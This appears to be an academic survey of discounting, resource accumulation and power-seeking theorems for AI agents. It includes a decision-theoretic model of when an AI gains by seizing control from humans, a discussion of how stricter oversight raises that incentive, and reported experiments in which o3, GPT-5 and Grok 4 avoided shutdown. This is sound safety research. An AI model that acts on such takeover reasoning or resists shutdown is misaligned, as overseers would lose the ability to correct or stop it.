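The logarithm is the limiting case, at m = 1, of a family of value functions c¹⁻ᵐ/(1 − m), in which a larger m means that extra spending loses value faster. For G = 1.1 and γ = 0.95, some members of the family give these results:

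| Value of spending c | Share spent per step | Growth of the fund per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1/c | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| ln c | 5% | 4.5% |
| √c | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| c | No optimal plan | No optimal plan |

A small change in patience can also remove the optimal plan. At γ = 0.96, an agent that values spending c at √c would want spending to grow by 11.5% per step. The fund can't grow by more than 10% per step, so no plan can sustain that growth.

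### The transversality condition

A plan can balance each step against the next and still not be optimal. With γ = 0.95 and a fund of 100 that grows by 10% per step, an agent with logarithmic value should spend 5 at the first step and 4.5% more at each later one. If it starts at 2.5 instead and raises its spending at the same rate, every pair of neighboring steps still balances, but half of the original fund would have covered all this spending. The agent never uses the other 50 units, which keep growing forever.

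Growth theory excludes such plans with the transversality condition,

γᵗ · u′(cₜ) · Kₜ → 0 as t increases,

where Kₜ is the fund at step t and u′(cₜ) is the value of a little extra spending at that step, per unit spent. In the optimal plan, the expression equals 20 × 0.95ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. In the plan that starts with 2.5, it approaches 20.

The condition is simpler when the last step is known. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, requires the stock left at the end, multiplied by the value of an extra unit, to be zero. An agent that would still gain from spending more must therefore leave nothing.

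The transversality condition allows endless accumulation, and the optimal fund in this example satisfies it while growing without limit. The condition excludes leaving part of the stock unused forever when spending it would add value.

Economists who study models with linear growth often assume that the condition holds. Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025) explain in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* that these models usually require a discount rate high enough to keep the present value of future capital finite. This assumption makes the problem solvable but leaves open what a more patient agent would do.

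In 1965, the economist Tjalling Koopmans found a case in which no optimal plan exists. A planner gives equal weight to the welfare of every present and future person, while the population grows exponentially. The planner can save now for a burst of consumption later, and the longer it waits, the more people will benefit. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Population growth has the same effect as a discount factor above 1. If the planner instead gives equal weight to each period, an optimal path exists even without discounting, because investment in this model has diminishing returns.

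### What ends accumulation

Limits on what the agent wants or can hold also stop it from postponing forever, even when value is otherwise linear.

Suppose the agent can spend only once and gains nothing from spending more than 10 units. Starting from 1 unit, it waits 24 steps, until it has 9.8 units, and then spends them all. An agent with γ = 0.99 waits only one step longer, because after that, having more units would gain it nothing.

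An agent accumulates much more when its goal recurs. If it can benefit from up to 10 units at every step, it uses none for the first 49 steps. By step 50, it has 110 units, enough to use 10 per step forever, and its stock stops growing.

An agent might keep accumulating because it is never certain of success, but discounting limits this too. At γ = 0.95, if an agent has a 96% chance of succeeding now, it has no reason to wait, because even certain success one step later would be worth only 95% as much as success now.

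A limited supply also ends accumulation. If the fund can't exceed 20 units, an agent with linear value fills it in about 32 steps. It then spends 1.8 units per step, about the most that growth can replace. Camacho and colleagues prove a similar result for value functions such as √c. If the discount rate is below the growth rate, the agent reaches the limit in finite time and stays there. If the discount rate is higher, the stock declines, and above a second, higher threshold the agent stops investing altogether.

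With the rates used here, the formula predicts that an agent with value √c reaches the limit after about 52 steps. Without a limit, the agent would pass 20 units after about 34 steps. The limit slows accumulation because it reduces what the agent can spend later, so the agent spends more at the start. But a patient agent still ends up holding all of the supply, leaving none for anyone else who needs it.

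The risk of losing the fund has a less certain effect. If the fund survives each step with probability s, an agent with linear value waits as long as sγG is above 1. In this example, it spends everything at once if the risk is above about 4.3% per step. If the risk is 2%, every delay still raises the expected value, even though the fund has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 steps and will almost certainly be lost eventually. An agent with logarithmic value reacts more gradually. At a risk of 5%, it spends about 10% per step instead of 5%, and the fund shrinks slowly. (This assumes that the value after a loss is a fixed amount.)

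If the risk rises with the size of the fund, the agent stops waiting once the risk passes that 4.3% threshold. For example, if each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, an agent that must spend everything at once does so at step 40, when it has 45 units. If the risk instead falls as the fund grows, the agent has another reason to accumulate.

### Diminishing growth and turnpikes

Growth often slows as a stock gets larger, because an agent makes the best investments first. Suppose x units left invested become 10√x units at the next step. An agent that always leaves 25 units invested has 50 at the next step and can spend 25. This is the most it can spend at every step forever. Economists call this level the golden rule.

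Holding more would be wasteful. An agent that keeps 36 units invested has 60 at each step and can spend only 24. If it cut its investment to 25 units, it could spend 11 more immediately and 1 more at every later step. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states the general result that if a stock stays above the golden rule in the long run, another path provides at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date.

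A discounting agent stops below the golden rule, at the point where one more invested unit would return 1/γ. In this example, it leaves 6.25 units invested at γ = 0.5, 22.6 at γ = 0.95 and 24.5 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent keeps a larger stock, but never more than 25 units.

Turnpike theorems describe how an agent with a long but finite horizon reaches such a level and later leaves it. The name comes from a comparison that Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow made in 1958. On a long trip, it's worth making a detour to the highway, wherever you start and finish.

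Suppose the agent has logarithmic value and γ = 0.95, and knows that step 100 is the last. Whether it starts with 1 unit or 500, its fund before spending stays within 5% of 47.5 units from step 7 to step 98. The agent then runs the fund down and spends everything left at the last step. If the last step were step 1,000, only the middle period, when the fund stays near 47.5 units, would be longer. In the contests between rivals, by contrast, a deadline at move 1,000 determined the first move.

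The turnpike can also be a path of rapid growth. With linear value and γG = 1.045, an agent with a known last step leaves the whole fund invested until that step, however distant it is. Turnpike theorems show that plans with different starting points and endings can have the same long middle. Whether the stock grows or settles at a fixed level during that middle depends on the agent's goal and investment opportunities. Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory as earlier work on convergent behavior, but their power-seeking theorems are about finite environments, where an optimal policy always exists.

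## What the instrumental convergence results assume about discounting

The agent in the previous section had one known goal. Researchers who study power-seeking AI usually don't know the goal, so they ask what behavior would be optimal for most goals. The main theorems, by Turner and colleagues, concern finite Markov decision processes. Some hold at every discount factor, but the best-known one, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, is about agents that maximize average reward and so don't discount.

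### Options, power and "most" goals

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Left and right each lead through a hallway to a room with two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one corner and must return there immediately after visiting the other. Once the agent enters a room or the shutdown state, it can't leave.

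To separate the environment from the goal, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits the policy makes to each state:

f(γ) = Σ γᵗ · (probability of being in each state at step t).

The entries of a visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the policy's value is the sum of each entry times its state's reward. At γ = 0.9, for example, an agent in the left-hand corner, where it can stay, has 10 discounted visits to allocate. It can make all 10 there, or alternate between the corners and make 5.26 in the left and 4.74 in the other. The agent's options are the visit distributions it can still choose from.

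Power is then the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the value of an optimal policy and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Either corner of the right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand corner where the agent can stay has

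(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 0, it rises to 2/3, the same as on the right. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't mind having to leave a good corner afterwards.

The word "most" also has a technical meaning. For any reward function, one can list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every such list, it is better at least as often as it is worse. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, though Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the reverse claim fails.

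Going right beats going left in this sense. If we swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, every option on the left becomes an option on the right. So whenever a reward function favors left, the swapped version favors right, which means at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left. The right-hand room also has an extra option, staying in the second corner, so for some reward functions going right is strictly better.

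### Results with and without discounting

Comparisons like this one hold at every γ, but they require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including every step along the way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy.

The shutdown result requires less symmetry because it doesn't involve discounting. It concerns agents that maximize average reward, which depends only on the states they keep visiting in the long run. Shutdown leads to one long-run outcome, while the rest of the environment usually contains many. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

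The size of the tendency depends on the environment. In the two-room example with independent uniform rewards, going right maximizes average reward for 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. If only the next step's reward counts, each choice is best for a third of reward functions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad presents the shutdown result as if it held at every discount factor, with going right always beating shutdown. A counterexample is possible in the same environment. Suppose six of the eight states are worth 1 and two are worth 0, which allows 28 arrangements. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in 7 arrangements, while the reverse is true in 6. The hallway makes the difference. If the hallway is worth 0, an agent going right loses a step's reward, and there is no hallway on the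 way to shutdown. Average reward ignores a single step, so without discounting going right wins by 7 to 1. (Entering one room or the other still beats shutdown by 7 to 2 with discounting, so the example doesn't suggest that discounting agents are drawn to shutdown.)

| Claim about most reward functions | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| States with more options have at least as much power | Every γ |
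| Moving toward more options is optimal, if they include an exact copy of the alternative | Every γ |
| Avoiding shutdown is optimal | Average reward only |
| Accumulating resources at other agents' expense is optimal | Conjecture for γ near 1 |

Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave it to future work to show that such actions are also optimal for most goals. In one of their examples, the route with more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

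The last claim in the table matters most for accumulation, but Turner and colleagues offer it only as an extrapolation. The previous section's patient agent behaved as the claim describes and ended up holding all of a limited supply, but it had one particular goal and nobody resisted it. The average-reward results also don't establish how soon an agent would accumulate resources, since no finite delay affects the average.

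An agent's discount factor tells us little unless we also know its reward function. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any γ and γ* between 0 and 1, a changed reward function can make the same policies optimal at γ* as the original does at γ. One way is to replace R(s) with

R(s) + (γ − γ*) · M(s),

where M(s) is the expected value of the best next state under the original reward and discount factor. For example, a patient agent that saves money for later purchases and an impatient one that gets a reward for holding money can behave identically. A low discount factor is therefore a poor safeguard if the reward already gives credit for resources.

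### Saklakov's takeover threshold

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, fixes the agent's goal and asks when it would pay to remove human control. The agent earns r per step while it is running. Under human control, it has a chance p at each step of permanent shutdown, after which it earns nothing. This risk lowers its effective discount factor to γ(1 − p), so its value is

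r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The agent can instead take control immediately, at a one-off cost C. It earns nothing during that step and r at every later one, which is worth

−C + γr/(1 − γ).

With r = 1, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, staying under human control is worth 50.25 and taking control is worth 99 − C. Taking control therefore gains the agent 48.75 − C, so it would give up almost 49 steps' reward to remove a 1% risk per step.

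If taking control costs nothing, the agent is indifferent when γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). This rearranges to (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0, and the solution below 1 is

γ = (1 − √p)/(1 − p) = 1/(1 + √p).

For p = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.909, where both choices are worth 10. Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. In the last column of the following table, takeover can fail, and failure leads to immediate shutdown.

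| γ | Value under human control | Value of certain takeover at no cost | Chance of success needed at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1 | Never worth trying |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 | Never worth trying |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999 | 9% |

The zero-cost threshold exists only because the agent loses a step's reward while taking control. If it kept earning during that step, a free takeover would raise its value by

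γpr/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))),

which is positive at every γ above 0. Even a very impatient agent would then take control. At γ = 0.99, however, the lost step hardly matters, since including it only lowers the gain from 49.75 to 48.75.

The assumption of certain success matters much more. At γ = 0.99, an attempt to take control is worthwhile only if it has at least a 51% chance of success, or 61% if the agent gives up 10 steps' reward to make it. At γ = 0.999, an attempt that gives up no reward needs only a 9% chance. The required chance keeps falling because the value of control grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the value of staying under human control can't exceed 1/p, or 100 steps' reward.

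This assumes that taking control removes every risk. Suppose the agent also has a 1% chance of failing at each step for some unrelated reason, whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, the gain from a free takeover that is certain to succeed falls from 48.75 to about 15.6. However patient the agent is, it needs at least a 51% chance of success to benefit from trying. An extremely patient agent would therefore accept a low chance of success only if it expected to be almost perfectly safe afterwards.

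Saklakov also cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that optimal policies avoid shutdown under almost all reward functions. Their theorems prove this only for "most" reward functions, meaning at least half of all arrangements. In the two-room environment, shutdown was the best choice for about a quarter of random reward functions.

### Patience and the shutdown button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied a similar problem in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his first theorem. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons by backward induction, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what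 it expects from running to what it expects from shutdown will reliably try to prevent the press.

A more patient agent gains more from preventing a button press. Suppose prevention lowers the chance that somebody presses the button from 10% to 2%, and the agent earns 1 per step forever if nobody presses it and nothing if somebody does. Prevention is then worth 0.08/(1 − γ), which is 0.8 at γ = 0.9, 8 at γ = 0.99 and 80 at γ = 0.999. Thornley concludes more generally that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. This is awkward for developers, because an agent has to be patient to carry out long projects.

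Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could change an agent's view of what will happen if it keeps running, since people usually have a reason for asking. An agent might also care about respecting such requests for its own sake, a possibility that Thornley's assumption of indifference to interference excludes.

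If a request convinces the agent that continuing to run would do harm at every step, patience instead gives it more reason to stop, because a patient agent gives that harm more weight. Patience makes the choice more important but doesn't determine which option the agent prefers. Thornley's best answer is that a request can have this effect only if the agent already cares about people or about their reasons. Thorstad accepts that an unconcerned agent would ignore the request, but wants an argument that training would produce such an agent.

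Experiments partly support Thorstad's reply. He reports a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models had a short task to finish, so their resistance is not evidence that they valued the distant future.

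Another approach is to change the agent's preferences about time. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to prefer one course of action to another only when both last the same length of time. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its run, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) no longer gives it a motive to protect itself.

Thorstad objects that neutrality about the length of a run makes agents less useful. In one small grid world, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the longer run offers far more reward. Developers could limit the loss by setting the length of each run, but only where they know in advance how long a task should take.

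### What counting goals can predict

Thorstad's more basic objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that Turner and colleagues' theorems address the wrong claim. An agent that resists shutdown does not necessarily want to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent might seek it to save the whales. The resource conjecture would help close this gap, but it has not been proved.

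A defender can point to Saklakov's model, in which an agent with an ordinary task takes control only to avoid shutdown. The model directly links avoiding shutdown to disempowering people, but only if takeover takes little effort and has a good chance of success. The theorems don't show that these conditions hold.

Thorstad also argues that the problem would have a suspiciously easy fix, which is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent only does something like count sheep in each state, it is as harmless there as if it had shut down. But Dreamland has more options than the two rooms, so by the same counting argument, going there is optimal for most goals. With 100 states in Dreamland and independent uniform rewards, entering it maximizes average reward for 97% of reward functions, compared with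 24% for the single shutdown state.

A defender of the theorems would naturally reply that a capable agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland is no more attractive than the original shutdown state. But as Thorstad points out, a defender who says this has given up counting states, and would then have to argue that the outside world contains more of the differences that agents care about. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

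Thorstad's third objection is that we can't learn which reward function an agent will have by counting the possible ones. He says he values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Preferences with those two values swapped are also possible, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make harm likely. Training might likewise make some reward functions far more probable than others. Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

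Later theorems are meant to describe training more closely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to decision-makers that need not be optimal, only retargetable, meaning that changing their parameters can direct them toward different outcomes. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. But the result still counts settings without showing which ones training favors.

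Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's 2023 theorem covers only reward functions that fit an agent's behavior in training. As Thorstad explains, they suppose that the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or move to other states outside its training. If a reward function favors shutdown and γ is high enough, shutdown becomes suboptimal when its reward is swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, and all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

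How high γ must be depends on how much longer the agent takes to reach the better state, so no single value is "near 1" for every environment. Suppose that, after the swap, shutdown is worth 0.5 per step and the other state is worth 1, but the other state takes k more steps to reach and the agent gets no reward on the way. Avoiding shutdown is then better if γᵏ is above 0.5. For 10 extra steps, γ must be above 0.933, and for 100 it must be above 0.993.

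Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. The best reply is that requests to shut down during a catastrophe may be much less familiar than theft. Thorstad agrees that training should include more of them, but says that this concern doesn't come from the theorem. Much therefore depends on how well training carries over to such requests, which a count of reward functions can't measure.

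### Gallow's competing biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the agent random desires and asks which choices instrumental rationality favors. Gallow finds biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and keeping options open. But Thorstad, discussing this work, notes that removing humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

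Two of these biases conflict when an agent considers seeking power. In an online comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow explained that an action leading to more choices is part of more possible plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best. But plans with many later choices tend to leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

Saklakov's model suggests one response. Staying under human control leaves the agent's survival to chance at every step, while a takeover that is sure to succeed settles it at once, so both biases favor taking control. If the takeover might fail, it adds its own risk, and Gallow's uncertainty applies again. The response therefore works best for an agent that is already powerful enough to be confident a takeover would succeed.

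### Tarsney's defense

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. It uses finite decision trees with no discount factor, in which all value comes from the final outcome. In this model, an agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

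Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities are random, with no outcome favored in advance. The results depend on what "a wider range" means. The table compares a stronger position with a weaker one.

| The stronger position offers | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| Every lottery of the weaker position, and others | More likely the stronger |
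| Every lottery of the weaker position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly the stronger |
| The weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and others | At least as likely the stronger |
| The same relabeled lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | More likely the stronger |

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results of this kind have practical consequences. An agent that strictly prefers a stronger position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. Survival and information also widen the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, at least under idealized conditions. The link to resources is weaker, because it assumes that more money or computing power helps with every goal.

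Many real choices fall outside the table. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 25%, with the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all such agents.

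The problem largely disappears if the agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position can be better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world with many strong competitors. In such a world, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want.

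Discounting limits this conclusion if power takes time to acquire. Suppose ten outcomes have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1. On average, the best outcome is worth 0.91 and an even lottery over all ten is worth 0.5. If each payoff comes only once, an agent with these average values would wait up to 59 steps for the power to choose any outcome, rather than take the lottery now, at γ = 0.99, but only 5 steps at γ = 0.9.

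Tarsney's framework could include delay by treating an early result and a late one as different outcomes. But if no outcome is favored in advance, an agent with random goals is as likely to prefer the late result as the early one. Discounting is therefore an assumption about an agent's goals that Tarsney's version of random goals does not include.

Thorstad's objection about training still applies, since an agent's goals may be far from random. Tarsney does not claim otherwise, and leaves open how hard it will be to give AI systems good goals. He responds to uncertainty about the probabilities by arguing that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be cause for serious worry.

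### Rivals as part of the environment

Unlike the theory of escalation, these theorems treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment. A Markov decision process can include a rival that retaliates, but only one that follows a fixed rule. The theorems therefore establish what is optimal for one agent, not which strategies form an equilibrium.

Patience can favor restraint when a rival retaliates, whereas Turner and colleagues conjecture that it favors accumulation at others' expense. In the arms race described earlier, building is optimal at every discount factor δ if the rival always shows restraint. If the rival responds to building by building forever, restraint is optimal whenever δ is at least 1/3. To predict which kind of rival an agent will face, we need to know what the rival would gain by retaliating.

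Two agents can also escalate when each has a policy that is optimal against an opponent other than the one it faces. In the dollar auction, bidding at every turn is optimal against an opponent that always stops. If developers optimize two agents separately against such an opponent and then match them with each other, both will bid without end. Lescanne's agents escalate in a similar way, but because they hold a mistaken belief, not because they were trained against the wrong opponent.

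Saklakov adds a game between humans and an AI, which is a step toward a theory with several decision-makers. The humans choose to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses to cooperate or fight. If taking control would lower the AI's payoff, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. Otherwise, Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace and both sides attack.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. If the AI would gain nothing by taking control, trust and cooperation still form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by deviating. If the AI would gain something, trust breaks down, but mutual attack may not be an equilibrium either. The AI gets 0 if it cooperates while the humans shut it down, and an unspecified "low" payoff if both sides fight. If the low payoff is negative, the AI would rather cooperate than fight humans who are shutting it down, but humans would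 rather not shut down an AI that cooperates. The only equilibrium is then for each side to randomize between attacking and cooperating.

Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown fixed in this game, though humans who fear a takeover would probably raise it. At γ = 0.99, raising the chance from 1% to 5% per step increases the AI's gain from a takeover that is certain to succeed and carries no penalty from 48.75 to about 82. Stricter oversight therefore gives the AI more reason to resist, unless it also makes resistance less likely to succeed.

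Saklakov only conjectures that, among several AIs, one with an incentive to seize power could draw the others into conflict. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. Tarsney points out that it need not disempower them. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and none will defer.

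## What horizon and discount rate a learned agent has

The models in the earlier sections give every agent a discount factor. Training doesn't give an agent one in the same sense, and people who talk about a learned agent's horizon or patience may mean different things:

- the training discount, which is the γ in the training algorithm
- the episode length, which is the number of steps over which the algorithm adds up rewards before starting afresh
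- the revealed time preference, which is the discount factor that best describes the trained agent's choices, if any does

Suppose a developer trains a bidding agent with γ = 1 on auctions of at most 50 moves, then lets it bid for a year. In training, a unit of profit counts the same at move 1 as at move 50, and profit after move 50 doesn't count because every auction has ended by then. Neither γ nor the 50-move limit determines whether the agent, three months into the year, will give up profit today for more next week, because it never faced that choice in training.

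Behavior doesn't reveal the training settings either. Turner and colleagues proved that a patient agent and an impatient one can behave identically if their reward functions differ. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares theories of waiting from biology, economics and machine learning, adds that diminishing returns, the need to reach a minimum for survival, and uncertainty combined with risk aversion can all look like discounting. Even a risk-neutral agent that takes 20 units now instead of 30 next month may do so only because it estimates less than a two in three chance of receiving the 30.

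### The effective horizon

Researchers call the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. About 63% of the total weight falls on the first 100 steps, but the horizon is not a cutoff, since a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Weight of a reward 10,000 steps away |
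|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | No limit from discounting | 100% | 100% |

The practical effect of a given γ depends on the length of a step. In a board game, a step is a move. For a language model, a step is usually one token, which is a word or part of a word, so 100 steps is only a short paragraph. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering, a γ of 0.99 would discount the reward for a correct answer to almost nothing at the first token.

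### Training without discounting

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning applies to language. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token. Episodes are therefore finite, and developers can leave γ at 1 without the total reward becoming infinite.

Several recent papers train reasoning models with a discount factor of γ = 1, including *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) and, in its main experiments, *TPPO* (2026). Both use versions of PPO, an algorithm that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

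The derivation in *TPPO* shows what γ = 1 implies when the only reward comes at the end. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value V of a partial answer is the chance that it will end up correct. The credit for adding token aₜ to the text sₜ is then

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A token that raises the chance of success from 40% to 55% gets a credit of 0.15, whether the answer ends 10 tokens later or 10,000.

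PPO also has a parameter λ, which is easy to mistake for a discount factor. The algorithm estimates a token's credit from later surprises in the predicted value, and gives a surprise k tokens ahead the weight (γλ)ᵏ. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, so a surprise 20 tokens ahead has a weight of 36%. Changing γ changes what the model is rewarded for, but changing λ only affects the estimate of credit. If the value predictions were exact, every λ would give the same credit on average.

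Even within an episode, an undiscounted objective (γ = 1) can favor speed. In the same paper, the objective subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the model's original behavior, so longer answers incur more penalties. If the average penalty were 0.0001, a 5,000-token answer would lose half the reward for being correct.

The training objective for these models is therefore closer to an undiscounted total reward over a finite episode than to a discounted sum over an unbounded horizon. The model chooses when to stop, but developers also limit the number of tokens, so the episode has a known maximum length. An agent that uses tools may have much longer episodes, but each still ends when the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The results about endless contests don't follow from such an objective.

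This evidence comes mainly from research models that solve problems with checkable answers. The largest developers seldom publish the discount factors they use for commercial agents.

### What a lower training discount does

Some researchers set γ below 1 to make answers shorter. A correct answer after T tokens is then worth γᵀ. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest expected length.

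How close the per-token discount factor γ is to 1 can change which method training favors. Suppose one method takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, while another takes 8,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the short method is worth 0.49 and the long one 0.40, so training favors the less accurate method. At γ = 0.99999, they are worth 0.59 and 0.83, so training favors the long one.

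In the paper's experiments, discounted training produced shorter answers than undiscounted training without a loss of accuracy. For each model, however, the comparison used the discounted run with the shortest answers among those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ can save tokens, but not that every γ near 1 will.

Discounting can also change how a model reasons. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which each type of reward had its own discount factor. A low γ worked best for the repetition penalty because it directed the penalty to the repeated tokens. The reward for a correct answer needed a higher γ. When that γ was too low, performance fell and the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an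 answer.

This looks like impatience, so the training discount can shape behavior. But the apparent impatience applied to tokens within an answer, and we can't infer from that how the model would choose between money this month and money next year. The model was also trained with two discounts at once, so it could not have acquired a single γ from training.

The episode boundary can matter as much as γ. When Ferraz and Houf trained their optimizing agent for the live auction, they judged each decision by the result of the current round, so training gave a concession no credit for the cheap win it made possible in the next round. Along with the shortage of examples in the training data, this may help explain why pairs that included an agent rarely took turns winning.

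### Choices between money now and money later

The simplest way to measure a language model's time preference is to ask it to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier payment regardless of the amounts.

Three years later, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite for newer models. The models answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Their discount rates, measured as k in the hyperbolic formula from the first section with delays in days, were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now at the human rate and about $87 at 0.005. The two studies used different models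 and methods, so they don't establish that language models have become more patient.

A second test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that such rates measure a stable preference. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Their main model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared.

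Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, gave a coherent answer in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Good performance on this test shows that a model can respect a deadline, which is necessary for planning, but it is weak evidence of how much the model values the future.

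*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary choices. A model that discounts should become less willing to wait as the delay grows and more willing as the extra payment grows. For most of the models in the study, including several that reason before answering, the fitted choices didn't follow this pattern. A researcher can still fit a discount rate to such answers, but it would predict the next choice poorly.

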